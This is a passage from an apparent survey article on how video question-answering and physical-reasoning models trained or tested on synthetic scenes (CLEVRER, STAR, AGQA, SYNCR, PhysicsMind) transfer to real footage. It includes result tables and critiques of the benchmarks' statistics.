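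### From simulated traffic to real lane changes

Driving provides a more direct test of skill transfer. In *Spatio-Temporal Scene-Graph Embedding for Autonomous Vehicle Collision Prediction*, Malawade, Yu and colleagues (2021) trained two collision predictors on simulated lane changes. They tested both, without further training, on 571 real lane-change clips from a Honda dataset recorded from a single car in California.

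The proposed model, SG2VEC, turns each frame into a scene graph before making a prediction. A detector finds the vehicles and other objects, and the system projects the image into a top-down view to estimate distances. It then links objects by distance, direction and lane. For example, a car within 10 feet gets the link "very near". One neural network summarises each graph, and a second processes the summaries in order to predict whether a collision is coming. The comparison model, DPM (Deep Predictive Model), is an end-to-end network that takes five small greyscale frames at a time and has no separate step for finding objects.

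Accuracy would be a poor measure here because a model that never predicted a collision or near miss would be right on the 88% of Honda clips that contain neither. Malawade and colleagues therefore relied mainly on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for random guessing. The last column averages the results for the two training sets.

| Model | Simulated, 271 clips | Simulated, 1,043 clips | Real clips, after transfer |
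|---|---|---|---|
| SG2VEC | 0.515 | 0.539 | 0.327 |
| DPM | 0.216 | 0.291 | 0.060 |

On real footage, SG2VEC kept about 62% of its average improvement over random guessing on synthetic data, while DPM kept about 24% and was barely better than chance. Malawade and colleagues attribute the drop in both models to the greater variety of roads, lighting and driving styles in the real clips. SG2VEC's score fell further when it was trained on the smaller simulated set, which they attribute to the amount of training data.

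They also suggest that SG2VEC transfers better because it uses scene graphs, which is plausible. A car eight feet away produces the same graph link in rendered and filmed images, while the pixels that DPM receives can be very different. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, since the two models also differ in other ways, including image resolution and how many past frames they use. A version of SG2VEC limited to five frames still scored well above DPM on the simulated clips, so the longer history doesn't explain SG2VEC's lead there.

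To estimate distances for the scene graph, someone also has to calibrate the view from above for each camera angle, using known measurements such as lane width. This takes about a minute, and footage from a single car needs only one calibration. Calibration is much harder for a second real dataset, which contains dashcam clips of actual crashes, because the clips come from many vehicles and some of the roads are snowy or unpaved, with no visible lane markings.

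Malawade and colleagues expected models trained in simulation to do poorly on these crash clips, so they didn't test that transfer. They trained both models directly on the clips instead, so this part of the study tests only whether the models' designs carry over to real footage. SG2VEC scored 0.402, even with a separate calibration for every clip and a retuned network. DPM scored −0.037, slightly worse than guessing.

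### General-purpose models with a simulator

Recent systems replace some of the specially trained parts with general-purpose models. The question parser is the easiest to replace. When Chen and colleagues reworded questions about ComPhy's synthetic videos, PCR's factual accuracy fell from 78.3% to 51.9%. Its parser, which had learned only the original templates, turned a question about a sphere with "a greater mass" into one about a sphere without charge. Replacing the parser with Qwen2.5, a large language model, raised accuracy to 69.7%.

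*SIMPACT* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model and a physics simulator to plan a robot arm's movements. From one colour image with depth measurements, pretrained tools outline the objects and estimate their 3D shapes and positions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro selects a suitable physics engine and estimates properties such as mass and friction. It then proposes ten sequences of movements, receives the simulated result of each, and revises its plan up to three times before the robot moves.

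Liu and colleagues ran ten trials on each of seven real tasks, among them pushing a carton without toppling it, stacking bowls and squeezing Play-Doh into a square. The robot succeeded in 50 of the 70 trials, but in only 10 when Gemini had to judge its plans without simulating them. Across 100 action sequences on five of the tasks, the simulation and the real robot had the same outcome in 89. In the other 11, the plan worked in simulation but failed on the real robot.

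SIMPACT adds no training and works from still images, so it can't show that a skill learned from synthetic video transfers. It is closer to evidence that a design transfers, because NS-DR's approach of using one part to describe the scene and another to predict its motion proved useful on real objects. However, SIMPACT measured success by whether a task was completed, not by whether a question about a video was answered correctly.

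General-purpose models solve only part of the perception problem. They can find a bowl or a pile of coffee beans without a closed list of shapes and colours, so they can also handle a striped mug. But SIMPACT has to infer the hidden side of each object from a single view, and Liu and colleagues trace its perception failures mainly to this step. Planning failures were more frequent than perception failures, especially when the robot had to tilt a box upright. In PhysMind, however, reconstruction was the main source of error.

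A still image also can't show the hidden properties that ComPhy tests, so Gemini has to estimate them from an object's appearance. For some tasks a rough estimate is enough. Gemini estimated the friction in the carton-pushing task at between 0.3 and 0.5. When Liu and colleagues tried values from 0.2 to 1, the success rate stayed at 80% or above. The rate dropped to 40% at 0.01 and to zero at 10.

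Another approach generates a video of what would happen instead of reconstructing the scene in 3D. *Integrating Simulation and Chain-of-thought Reasoning in Multimodal-Language Models For Physical Reasoning* (Wang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) uses a fine-tuned video generator as the simulator. For a counterfactual question, Gemini 3 Pro determines what to change in the scene, such as removing a stick, and an image generator edits the starting frames. The video generator continues from those frames, and a vision-language model answers the question from the resulting video. Because simulation takes a lot of computation, a small trained network first uses the question and the opening frame to choose between simulation and chain-of-thought, in which the model reasons step by step in words.

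Simulation helped most with counterfactual questions. It beat chain-of-thought by 10% with Gemini 3 Pro and by 17% with the much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B on counterfactual questions about fluid running through an hourglass-like set-up. Chain-of-thought beat simulation by 27% on questions about the properties of bouncing balls, such as which deforms more. The controller learned some of this pattern without being given the question types. With Gemini as the main model, it sent 48% of counterfactual questions to the simulator but only 28% of property questions.

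This system still depends on perception, first to understand the original scene and then to interpret the generated video. Even with simulation, Gemini's best score on the fluid counterfactuals was 54.1%, with half credit for partly correct answers. When Wang and colleagues had Gemini reason at greater length about the generated video, the score fell to 43.5%. Their questions came from two physics benchmarks, ContPhy and PhysBench, and they gave no separate result for filmed video, so it is unclear whether the gain from simulation would hold on real footage.

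## From toy objects to people: neuro-symbolic reasoning on STAR

Filmed billiard balls, blocks and magnets obey simple physical laws, but a physics engine cannot calculate what people do while tidying a bedroom. STAR tests whether CLEVRER's approach can still work on videos of human activity. Wu and colleagues kept CLEVRER's generated questions, functional programs and full scene descriptions, but replaced the colliding objects with people at home. They also built a model, Neuro-Symbolic Situated Reasoning (NS-SR), and measured how its accuracy fell as they removed correct annotations. Without any correct annotations, NS-SR did no better than a network that never received the video.

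### How a home video becomes a question

STAR's 22,000 clips come from about 9,000 videos in Charades, a dataset of everyday indoor activities. A situation hypergraph describes what happens in each clip. Within a single frame, the hypergraph is a scene graph, with relations such as "holding" or "on". An action such as putting a cup on a table lasts for many frames, so a hyperedge links all the frame graphs that belong to that action. Actions can overlap. The graphs use 111 actions, 28 kinds of object and 24 relations, while CLEVRER has only three kinds of event.

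The action labels come from Charades, and the relations between people and objects come from Action Genome's annotations of the same videos. For relations between two objects, Wu and colleagues ran an automatic detector. They also added relations by rule. For example, if a person is on a chair and the chair is to the left of a table, the person is also to the left of the table. Some of the relations STAR treats as correct are therefore a model's predictions, and the detector's mistakes can end up in the answer key.

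Interaction questions are about what the person did, and sequence questions are about what they did before or after something else. Prediction questions are about what they will do next, and feasibility questions are about what they are able to do. Every question has four options. One wrong option draws on other things that happened in the same situation, another comes from a different video, and the third is a very common answer to that type of question. The third effectively misleads models that favor common answers. A model that always picks the most common answer from the training set averages only 17.4%, well below the 25% expected by chance.

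One question about a 6.5-second clip in *star bench*, a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, is "What else is the person able to do with the food?" The options are to take it, put it down, hold it or tidy it up. In outline, a program for this question finds the food in the hypergraph, collects the actions connected to it, discards those the clip has already shown and returns what is left. This is "take the food", which matches the first option.

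A person with food in front of them could probably physically do all four. "Take the food" is presumably correct because the annotations record that action. STAR's feasibility labels rely on what people actually did, because nobody can rerun a home video to find out what else was possible, the way CLEVRER's simulator can rerun a scene without one of its objects. Only 77.5% of the feasibility questions passed the crowd workers' check for ill-posed questions, the lowest share of any question type.

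### NS-SR, part by part

NS-SR has the same four-part structure as NS-DR, but most of the parts have harder tasks. Its video parser uses separate networks to detect people and objects in selected frames, detect the relations between them, and trace the person's pose. For sequence and feasibility questions, which mention an action, a pretrained recogniser also labels the actions in the clip.

The transition model replaces NS-DR's motion predictor. It is a transformer that receives the detected objects and relations as a sequence of tokens and fills in the rest of the hypergraph, including actions that haven't happened yet. It predicts labels, such as "open" or "on", instead of positions and velocities. During training, Wu and colleagues also hide objects from the model and have it reconstruct them, because many objects in home videos are blurred or out of view.

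Two small networks translate the question and the options into programs made from five types of operation. The executor runs these programs on the hypergraph. It treats every label as either present or absent, so if the transition model labels opening a cupboard as closing it, the executor cannot correct the error. DCL's graded scores tolerated labeling errors better on CLEVRER.

### Taking the annotations away

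Wu and colleagues looked for the weak part of NS-SR by replacing its parts' predictions with correct annotations, called oracle inputs, and then withdrawing them in stages. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the average of the four question types in the last column.

| Correct annotations supplied | Interaction | Sequence | Prediction | Feasibility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
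| Hypergraphs, but not programs | 99.97 | 99.98 | 99.98 | 99.97 | 99.98 |
| Objects, relations and programs | 42.6 | 46.3 | 43.4 | 43.9 | 44.0 |
| Objects and programs | 37.5 | 38.7 | 38.5 | 38.2 | 38.2 |
| Programs only | 30.9 | 31.8 | 30.2 | 29.7 | 30.7 |
| Nothing | 30.9 | 31.8 | 30.2 | 29.7 | 30.7 |

STAR generates its answers by running these programs on these hypergraphs, so running them again must score 100%. This score confirms that the executor works, but it doesn't show that the reasoning would be easy for a system with accurate perception. The perfect score on prediction questions also means that the supplied hypergraphs include the part of the action that the clip hides, because the visible part isn't enough to determine the answer.

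The model's score drops by 56 points when it has to build the hypergraph itself, which is three quarters of the gap between a perfect score and chance. It still receives the correct objects and relations, so it mainly has to work out the actions and what comes next. This is difficult because the same relation fits many actions. For example, a person touching a cupboard door may be about to open, close or wipe it.

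Accuracy falls another 6 points when NS-SR has to detect relations and 7.5 more when it has to detect objects. Wu and colleagues conclude that relations are harder to detect than objects, but the drop for objects in their table is slightly larger. The experiment can't really settle this, because the order in which annotations are removed affects the size of each drop. NS-SR is only 13 points above chance by the time it has to detect objects, so its accuracy has little room to fall. It also has to find relations between objects it may have misidentified. Ranking the two would require removing each kind of annotation separately.

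Replacing the correct programs with parsed ones barely lowers accuracy, as on CLEVRER, because STAR's questions also follow templates. Wu and colleagues deliberately kept the language simple and provide STAR-Humans, a separate set of human-written questions, as a harder test.

### The reversal

NS-DR beat the first end-to-end baselines on every CLEVRER question type, but NS-SR did worse than the end-to-end baselines on STAR. The next table adds SHG-VQA, a later model from *Learning Situation Hyper-Graphs for Video Question Answering* (Khan, Kuehne and colleagues, 2023).

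| Model | Interaction | Sequence | Prediction | Feasibility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, text only | 32.7 | 34.2 | 30.0 | 29.3 | 31.5 |
| NS-SR | 30.9 | 31.8 | 30.2 | 29.7 | 30.7 |
| HCRN | 39.1 | 38.2 | 28.8 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| ClipBERT | 39.8 | 43.6 | 32.3 | 31.4 | 36.8 |
| SHG-VQA | 48.0 | 42.0 | 35.3 | 32.5 | 39.5 |

BERT, a language model that receives only the question and options, scores less than a point above NS-SR, a gap that could be noise. ClipBERT, an end-to-end neural model that learns from a few short samples of each video, beats NS-SR by six points, which is too large a gap to be noise. Nearly all of its advantage is on interaction and sequence questions. On the two question types about unseen events, no model from the original study did much better than BERT.

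Here the neuro-symbolic design failed to transfer. Wu and colleagues trained NS-SR on STAR itself, using annotations of objects and relations that the end-to-end models didn't need. They didn't start from a model trained on CLEVRER, so the result doesn't show whether skills learned there would help. NS-SR is also only one implementation, which they built mainly to diagnose the benchmark. Real footage can't fully explain the reversal, since Aloe had already overtaken NS-DR on CLEVRER without using programs.

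Khan and colleagues' results suggest that the graph was useful and that the rigid executor was the bigger problem. SHG-VQA learns to predict a graph of the actions and relations in each frame, then uses a transformer instead of a rigid executor to answer the question from that graph. When the answering network received the question and video features without a graph, it averaged 30.8%. Replacing the video features with the predicted graph raised this to 39.5%, and supplying both gave 39.2%.

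On the validation set, a version trained on correct graphs got 91.9% of interaction questions and 80.5% of sequence questions right, compared with 47.1% and 42.5% for the version that predicted its own graphs. So a learned answerer makes mistakes even with a perfect graph, unlike NS-SR's rules, but it seems to do better than they do with a faulty one. The comparison with NS-SR is loose because the two models also build their graphs differently.

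Correct graphs improved accuracy only slightly on questions about the future, by 3.4 points on prediction questions, to 41.2%, and by 1.8 points on feasibility questions, to 35.4%. These graphs apparently cover only what the clip shows, unlike the ones NS-SR used to reach 100%, so a model that perceived the clip perfectly would still have gotten most of these questions wrong.

### AGQA: a different winner

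AGQA (Action Genome Question Answering) is a second test that uses the same source of home videos. Its questions also come from programs that run on scene graphs, and a typical one is "What did the person hold after putting a phone down?" (*AGQA*, 2021). Its balanced version has 3.9 million questions, and *AGQA* found that human annotators agreed with 86% of the answers they checked. *AGQA 2.0* (Grunde-McLaughlin, 2022) balanced the answers more strictly, which left 2.27 million questions.

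*Neural-Symbolic VideoQA* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents a neuro-symbolic model for these videos. One network detects objects and relations in each frame, and another detects actions with their start and end times. If a question mentions putting down "the object they were taking", for example, the model's executor searches the relations, finds that the person was taking a blanket, and replaces the phrase with "blanket". It can then look up when the person put the blanket down and compare that time with the time of another event.

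Liang and colleagues tested their model, NS-VideoQA, on AGQA Decomp, a version of AGQA that breaks complex questions into simpler ones. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the question types. HCRN and PSAC are end-to-end neural models.

| Question type | HCRN | PSAC | NS-VideoQA | NS-VideoQA, correct scene symbols | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an object is present | 31.7 | 88.1 | 96.3 | 99.9 | 92.0 |
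| Longest or shortest action | 0.0 | 1.8 | 53.7 | 100.0 | 76.0 |
| Choice between two things | 20.6 | 26.9 | 31.9 | 84.7 | 88.0 |
| Two conditions combined | 50.2 | 44.8 | 51.1 | 53.9 | 76.0 |
| First or last | 0.0 | 4.3 | 13.2 | 46.0 | 88.0 |
| Overall | 12.4 | 15.0 | 23.5 | 74.5 | 84.4 |

Here the neuro-symbolic model won, even against HCRN, which had beaten NS-SR on STAR. Start and end times for each action are a clear advantage when a question requires comparing how long actions lasted. But the neural models it faced were weak. HCRN's zeros may mean that it never learned to give the right kind of answer, and *AGQA* had already found that HCRN did worse with the video than without it on some yes-or-no questions, including those about duration. Khan and colleagues' SHG-VQA beat HCRN by 49.2% to 42.1% on AGQA 2.0, but Liang and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

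Perception is again the largest source of error, since correct scene symbols add 51 points overall. But even with correct symbols, NS-VideoQA scores barely above 50% on questions that combine two conditions, and it answers fewer than half of the "first or last" questions correctly. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous reasoning rules can cause errors when the symbols are right. Such errors could not appear on STAR, because its answer key came from the same programs.

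### Pretrained perception and the best recent scores

End-to-end video-language models have since far exceeded all of these STAR results. *PerceptionLM* (2025) reports the highest score among the systems compared here, 84.9%, for its 8-billion-parameter model, PLM-8B. The table compares it with other video-language models and three systems that answer in explicit steps.

| System | How it answers | STAR accuracy (%) |
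|---|---|---|
| PLM-8B | End to end | 84.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | End to end | 77.6 |
| GPT-4o | End to end | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | End to end | 68.1 |
| ENTER | Event graph and generated code | 67.1 |
| TraveLER | Several cooperating agents | 44.9 |
| ViperGPT | Generated code | 41.6 |

These figures aren't exactly comparable with the earlier averages, which give each question type equal weight. Interaction and sequence questions make up 84% of the 7,098 STAR questions counted in *Cross-modal Causal Relation Alignment for Video Question Grounding* (2025). With that mix, ClipBERT would have scored about 40.5% overall instead of 36.8%, and NS-SR would have gained only half a point. Both changes are very small compared with the progress made since those models.

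PLM's lead probably comes largely from its training data. Even the 1-billion-parameter version scored 83.7% on STAR, 13 points above GPT-4o, but it was 23 points behind GPT-4o on the general benchmark Video-MME. *PerceptionLM*'s training set includes 2.4 million human-checked questions and answers, with an emphasis on the details of human activity. So its STAR score is a poor measure of how much better it would reason about unfamiliar footage.

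ViperGPT and TraveLER show that pretrained perception alone was not enough to make the modular approach work. Shi, Di and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *Enhancing Video-LLM Reasoning via Agent-of-Thoughts Distillation* by testing the tools that such systems use. On STAR's training set, they gave each tool the correct results of all earlier steps. The best language model they tested broke 85.7% of questions into the right steps. The best object detector's boxes overlapped the correct ones by 63% on average (the area they share divided by the total area they cover). But the best tool for finding when an event happened reached only 24.7% on the same measure applied to time, and the best action recogniser named the right action in only 18.2% of cases.

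Years after NS-SR, recognising actions was still the hard part, and pretrained object detectors didn't solve it. When Shi and colleagues combined the tools into a full system, it produced correct answers with steps that a language model judged sound for only about 11,200 of STAR's 45,700 training questions. They trained an end-to-end model on these successes instead of using the modular system to answer questions.

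*ENTER* (Ayyubi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came much closer to the end-to-end models by changing how the system describes the video. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first writes a detailed caption, using words such as "after" and "due to" to make the relations between events explicit. It then turns the caption into a graph of events and writes Python code to search the graph for the answer. Unlike ViperGPT, which writes its code from the question alone, ENTER also has the graph available when it writes the code. If the graph lacks something, ENTER can go back to the video for more detail.

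Without training on STAR, ENTER scored 67.1%, within about three points of GPT-4o. It did about as well on prediction (67.2%) and feasibility (69.1%) as on the other question types. There is no STAR score for Gemini 1.5 Flash alone, but on NExT-QA, another benchmark of real video, ENTER beat it 75.1% to 70.4%. The graph may not account for all of that gain, because ENTER also uses GPT-4 to choose among the answer options. This makes ENTER less neuro-symbolic than NS-SR, since its code only gathers evidence and a neural network selects the answer.

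Neural models can also benefit from explicit relations without running any program. *REVEAL* (2025) trains a model to represent a video through the relations in it. The model was 2.5 points more accurate on STAR than a baseline with the same vision and language networks, and the largest gains were on prediction (6.6 points) and feasibility (6.2 points).

High multiple-choice scores may still overstate how well models anticipate what people will do. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) gave a video-language model 300 of STAR's prediction questions without the answer options. The model declined to answer 79.3% of them and got 9.7% right. After fine-tuning that included 147 examples of sensible guesses about other videos, it got 25.7% right. Some of its wrong answers may have been reasonable, since a person can do many things next and the grader compared each answer with a single correct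 option. But a model given four options only has to pick the most plausible one, which is much easier than naming the action itself.

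## Do scores on synthetic scenes track scores on real footage?

General-purpose video-language models can answer questions about synthetic and real footage without training on either benchmark. If the models that score higher on synthetic footage also reliably score higher on real footage, people could use a cheap simulated test to pick a model for real video. In one comparison of 17 models, scores on the two kinds of footage agreed strongly, but the two benchmarks used different scenes and questions. In a much smaller test, which used filmed and simulated versions of the same experiment, the models' rankings on the two versions were almost unrelated.

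### SYNCR's eight tasks

The 17-model comparison comes from SYNCR, which Ghazanfari and colleagues built from three sources. CLEVRER provides its original collision videos. Kubric, a tool for simulating and rendering objects, generates scenes of 10 to 15 moving objects, recorded by three virtual cameras at once. Habitat, an indoor navigation simulator, provides walkthroughs of scanned real interiors, so these clips look more like real footage than the others.

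Every question requires the model to relate two to four clips. In the ordering task, gaps of 0.3 to 0.6 seconds between segments stop a model from matching the last frame of one segment to the first frame of the next. In the speed task, the model has to choose the object with the highest peak speed from four options, the two fastest objects in each of two videos.

The table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent. The "best open model" is the highest scorer in each row among the 17 open-weight models, and "people" is the majority vote of four graduate students, with ties counted as wrong. Guessing scores 20% on the task of comparing collision counts and 25% on the other tasks.

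| Task | Source | Best open model | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put shuffled segments in order | CLEVRER | 66.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Compare collision counts | CLEVRER | 41.0 | 60 | 100 |
| Find the fastest object | CLEVRER | 29.8 | 20 | 68 |
| Align three camera views in time | Kubric | 31.0 | 88 | 100 |
| Find the nearest object in 3D | Kubric | 39.0 | 52 | 76 |
| Find the same object in another clip | Habitat | 56.2 | 88 | 92 |
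| Count distinct objects | Habitat | 30.4 | 48 | 92 |
| Plan a route between rooms | Habitat | 32.8 | 60 | 88 |
| Average | | 37.5 | 64.5 | 89.5 |

GPT-6 Astra's scores on CLEVRER clips range from perfect to no better than guessing. Its ordering score fell from 100% to 24% when it received only one of the clips, so that score does depend on comparing them. It scored 20% on judging speed, which a model needs to do to predict collisions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 4% on speed, far worse than guessing, so it must have systematically chosen the wrong objects. People also found the speed task hard, even though Ghazanfari and colleagues had removed near ties.

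The scores for GPT-6 Astra and for people may be less precise than they seem. Ghazanfari and colleagues report using 100 questions per task for people and proprietary models, and 500 for open models. But all 40 scores for people and the four proprietary models are multiples of four, which is what 25 questions per task would produce and would be extremely unlikely with 100. With 25 questions, the margin of error on the speed score would be about 16 points instead of 8.

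### How closely the rankings match

Ghazanfari and colleagues compared the open models' average SYNCR scores with their scores on two parts of MVU-Eval, a benchmark whose questions each involve several real videos. The rank correlation was 0.86 for the temporal reasoning questions and 0.92 for the comparison questions. Some general benchmarks, such as MVBench, would not suit this test because they include CLEVRER clips.

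A rank correlation ignores how far apart the scores are and uses only the order of the models. When there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For temporal reasoning the squared differences add up to 118, which gives 0.86. Sixteen of the 17 models differ by four places or fewer. The exception is InternVL3.5-38B, which ranks second on SYNCR but joint eighth on the real videos.

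Models can rank similarly on synthetic and real footage even when their scores are very different. Qwen3-VL-32B averages 37.5% on SYNCR and 70.5% on MVU-Eval's temporal reasoning, so a SYNCR score isn't a good estimate of accuracy on real footage.

To account for larger models doing better on both benchmarks, Ghazanfari and colleagues calculated partial correlations, which measure how well the two rankings agree after controlling for model size. These were 0.78 for temporal reasoning and 0.87 for comparison. The agreement also held among the seven Qwen models alone, at 0.90 and 0.93.

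Correcting for size doesn't remove the effect of general ability, though. LLaVA-OneVision 72B is one of the two largest models tested, but it ranks 14th on SYNCR and joint 14th on temporal reasoning. A model may do badly on both benchmarks because it extracts little from video frames or can't follow instructions. For example, three models scored below chance on the comparison questions because they often failed to give a readable answer. General ability could produce the correlations by itself, so Ghazanfari and colleagues call them evidence only of "trend alignment".

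SYNCR's three CLEVRER tasks can also be checked separately using the published scores. Their rank correlations with real temporal reasoning are 0.87 for ordering, 0.69 for comparing collision counts and −0.25 for finding the fastest object. With 17 models, the last figure is indistinguishable from zero. All the open models scored between 17% and 30% on speed, so their order on that task is probably mostly noise. Whether CLEVRER clips rank models usefully therefore depends on the question and on whether any of the models can answer it.

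The high overall correlation also comes partly from including very weak models. Among the eight models with the highest SYNCR averages, the correlation falls to 0.37 for temporal reasoning and 0.48 for comparison. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, but the 0.86 correlation is not a reliable guide for choosing between good models.

### When a high correlation hides reversals

On driving footage, individual models can swap places even when the overall rankings agree. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models on driving videos with artificial rain, snow, fog or darkness, and on videos recorded in real bad weather or at night. Only the weather or darkness is artificial in the first set, so it is not synthetic video like CLEVRER. Across the 23 models, average accuracy on the artificial conditions and overall accuracy on the real videos have a rank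 correlation of about 0.87, calculated from the published scores.

Google's Gemma 4 31B beat Cosmos-Reason2 32B by 3.4 to 7.0 percentage points in all four artificial conditions, but lost to it by 5.2 to 7.4 points in all four real ones. InternVL3.5-38B also beat Cosmos-Reason2 in every artificial condition and lost to it in every real one. As He and colleagues point out, the two sets have different scenes and questions, so the artificial weather may not have caused the reversal. Still, anyone who used the artificial set to choose between Gemma and Cosmos-Reason2 for real driving footage would have picked the model that scored lower on it.

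Matching the questions more closely doesn't guarantee better agreement between synthetic and real scores. *RealityBench* (2026) tests 22 models on rendered frames and real photographs with the same three kinds of question. The rank correlations between the two sets of scores were 0.68 for reading a tape measure, 0.79 for identifying which side of a car is visible and 0.63 for judging how badly a panel is damaged. The benchmark uses still images, so it doesn't test whether the rankings agree on questions about motion.

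### One experiment, filmed and simulated

*PhysicsMind* reduces the differences between its real and synthetic tests by using the same physical experiment in both. A hand holds up an irregular object that hangs from a string, then lets it go. Models must identify where the suspension point is relative to the object's centre and which way the object will rotate. The benchmark has 20 filmed and 20 simulated videos of these centre-of-mass scenes. It also covers levers and inertia, but all the lever videos are simulated and all the inertia videos are filmed, so neither topic allows a comparison.

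According to the paper's protocol, the question-answering models receive an image rather than the moving clip. The table gives their overall accuracy in percent.

| Model | Real | Simulated | Simulated minus real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.0 | 35.0 | −35.0 |
| o4-mini | 52.5 | 27.5 | −25.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0 | 32.5 | −17.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.5 | 17.5 | −15.0 |
| Grok 4 | 42.5 | 27.5 | −15.0 |
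| DeepSeek-VL2 | 55.0 | 57.5 | +2.5 |
| GLM-4.5V | 35.0 | 37.5 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.5 | 40.0 | +7.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.0 | 37.5 | +12.5 |

All five closed models, the first five in the table, scored higher on real images, while the four open models scored slightly or moderately higher on simulated ones. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.02. GPT-5, for example, ranks first on real images and fifth on simulated ones.

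However, the test is very small. The scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests 40 questions per column, although the paper lists only 40 for both sets together. At 40 per column, GPT-5's gap is 14 questions, which is too large to plausibly be chance. A 15-point gap is six questions, which could be chance for any one model, and a 2.5-point gap is one question. Samples this small would also weaken the rank correlation even if the models' true abilities matched perfectly.

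Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Another table gives DeepSeek-R1 48% on centre-of-mass questions and has several models' position and rotation scores swapped. Using the higher DeepSeek-R1 score for real images raises the rank correlation only to 0.15.

*PhysicsMind* attributes the closed models' advantage on real images to their training on web images, which look more like a filmed tabletop than stylised graphics. It suggests open models rely more on the clean edges and plain backgrounds of simulated scenes. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test them. The simulated scenes come from a two-dimensional physics engine. CLEVRER's shaded, three-dimensional scenes look more like photographs, so the drop might be smaller on CLEVRER.

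Models that generate video showed nearly the opposite pattern. They received the first frame and a text description, and had to produce the motion that follows. *PhysicsMind* measures the overlap between the generated object and the correct one (shared area divided by total area covered; higher is better) and the distance between their centres (in pixels; lower is better).

| Video generator | Overlap, real | Overlap, simulated | Distance, real | Distance, simulated |
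|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 0.019 | 0.152 | 108 | 104 |
| Sora 2 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 121 | 99 |
| LTX-Video | 0.005 | 0.028 | 76 | 102 |
| CogVideoX1.5 | 0.014 | 0.071 | 223 | 206 |
| Pyramid Flow | 0.012 | 0.061 | 323 | 131 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.136 | 0.184 | 181 | 90 |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 0.009 | 0.168 | 217 | 206 |

Of the seven generators, all but Sora 2 had more overlap on simulated scenes than on real ones, and all but LTX-Video placed the object's centre more accurately. *PhysicsMind* attributes the gap to the clutter, varied lighting and unclear boundaries of real scenes. A generator has to reproduce all of these, whereas a model that answers a question can ignore most of them. Part of the gap could also be measurement error, because the automatic tool that outlines the objects may make more mistakes on real images.

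Even the best overlap is only 0.18, so these comparisons are mostly between failures. *CRONOS* (2026), a simulated benchmark of physical consistency in generated video, found less difference. Its team re-created three kinds of physical event with three real objects and generated 315 videos from the recordings. These videos showed the same kinds of error as in simulation, including objects that stopped for no reason, changed shape or moved backwards. The team concluded that the gap between simulated and real scenes was small. But generators can make the same kinds of error in both settings and still make them more often in one.

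### Perception, physics and the final answer

Rankings could also agree because models use the same shortcuts on both benchmarks. *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models* therefore tests whether models that get the final answer right also understand the scene. It covers six models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, on the simulated benchmarks CLEVRER, Physion and Physion++. In the last two, the model must predict whether an object will reach a target.

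The study added three perception questions and two physics questions to 2,110 Physion and Physion++ videos. The perception questions covered the moving object, its target and anything that might block or hide it, while the physics questions covered motion and spatial relations. Most models did better on the perception questions, but they were about as accurate at predicting the outcome whether or not they got all of those questions right. GPT-4o predicted correctly on 56.0% of the videos where it passed the perception test and 54.4% of those where it failed. Across the six models, the difference ranged from −2.5 to +3.4 points. The gap was larger on the physics test for o1, which predicted correctly 60.1% of the time when it passed and 48.6% when it failed, but two models predicted less accurately when they passed.

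The link was also weak on CLEVRER, where the study compared counterfactual answers with answers to the other question types. GPT-4o answered 59.1% of descriptive questions correctly on videos where it judged every counterfactual option correctly, and 54.1% where it judged none correctly. On explanatory questions, it scored lower on the first group of videos (53.1%) than on the second (57.1%). Predictive accuracy was higher on the first group for some models and lower for others. The explanatory and predictive percentages for the first group are consistent with only 11 to 32 videos per model, so even large differences may be noise.

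The study concludes that models sometimes get the right answer for the wrong reasons. That could well be true on CLEVRER, where most counterfactual questions don't require working out a changed course of events. On the Physion benchmarks, guessing is a simpler explanation. The models were right about half the time on questions with two possible answers, so many of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which don't depend on understanding the scene. Stronger models might show a closer link between understanding the scene and answering correctly. The pattern did extend beyond CLEVRER, but all three datasets are simulated, so the study can't establish whether it holds on real footage.

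### What CLEVRER counts as a cause

A model's answers about what caused an event in a CLEVRER scene may differ from the dataset's labels even if its analysis of the scene is perfect. To measure this, Mao and colleagues had people judge causes in CLEVRER's videos. Because these videos are synthetic, any disagreement comes from the labels rather than from a switch to real footage.

Annotators wrote and checked descriptions of events, then rated on a five-point scale how responsible one event was for another. Mao and colleagues counted ratings of four or five as causes. CLEVRER's rule counts almost any earlier event involving the same object as a cause. On a sample of 50 videos, it therefore identified 96% of the causes that people did, but people agreed with only 62% of the causes it identified.

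Mao and colleagues also tested an apparently more principled definition, which counts an earlier event as a cause if removing its objects prevents the later event, but it did no better. It identified only 54% of the causes that people did, and people agreed with 61% of the causes it identified. Part of the rule's advantage may come from wording, because annotators judged what was "responsible for" an event, the phrase CLEVRER uses, rather than what "caused" it.

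The resulting benchmark, CLEVRER-Humans, has 1,413 questions. The table shows per-question accuracy in percent for models trained only on the original CLEVRER. The first column covers CLEVRER's explanatory questions, the type CLEVRER-Humans replaces.

| Model | CLEVRER | CLEVRER-Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 16.5 | 30.1 |
| NS-DR | 79.6 | 32.0 |
| VRDP | 91.9 | 31.6 |
| Aloe | 96.0 | 26.9 |
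| People | – | 71.4 |

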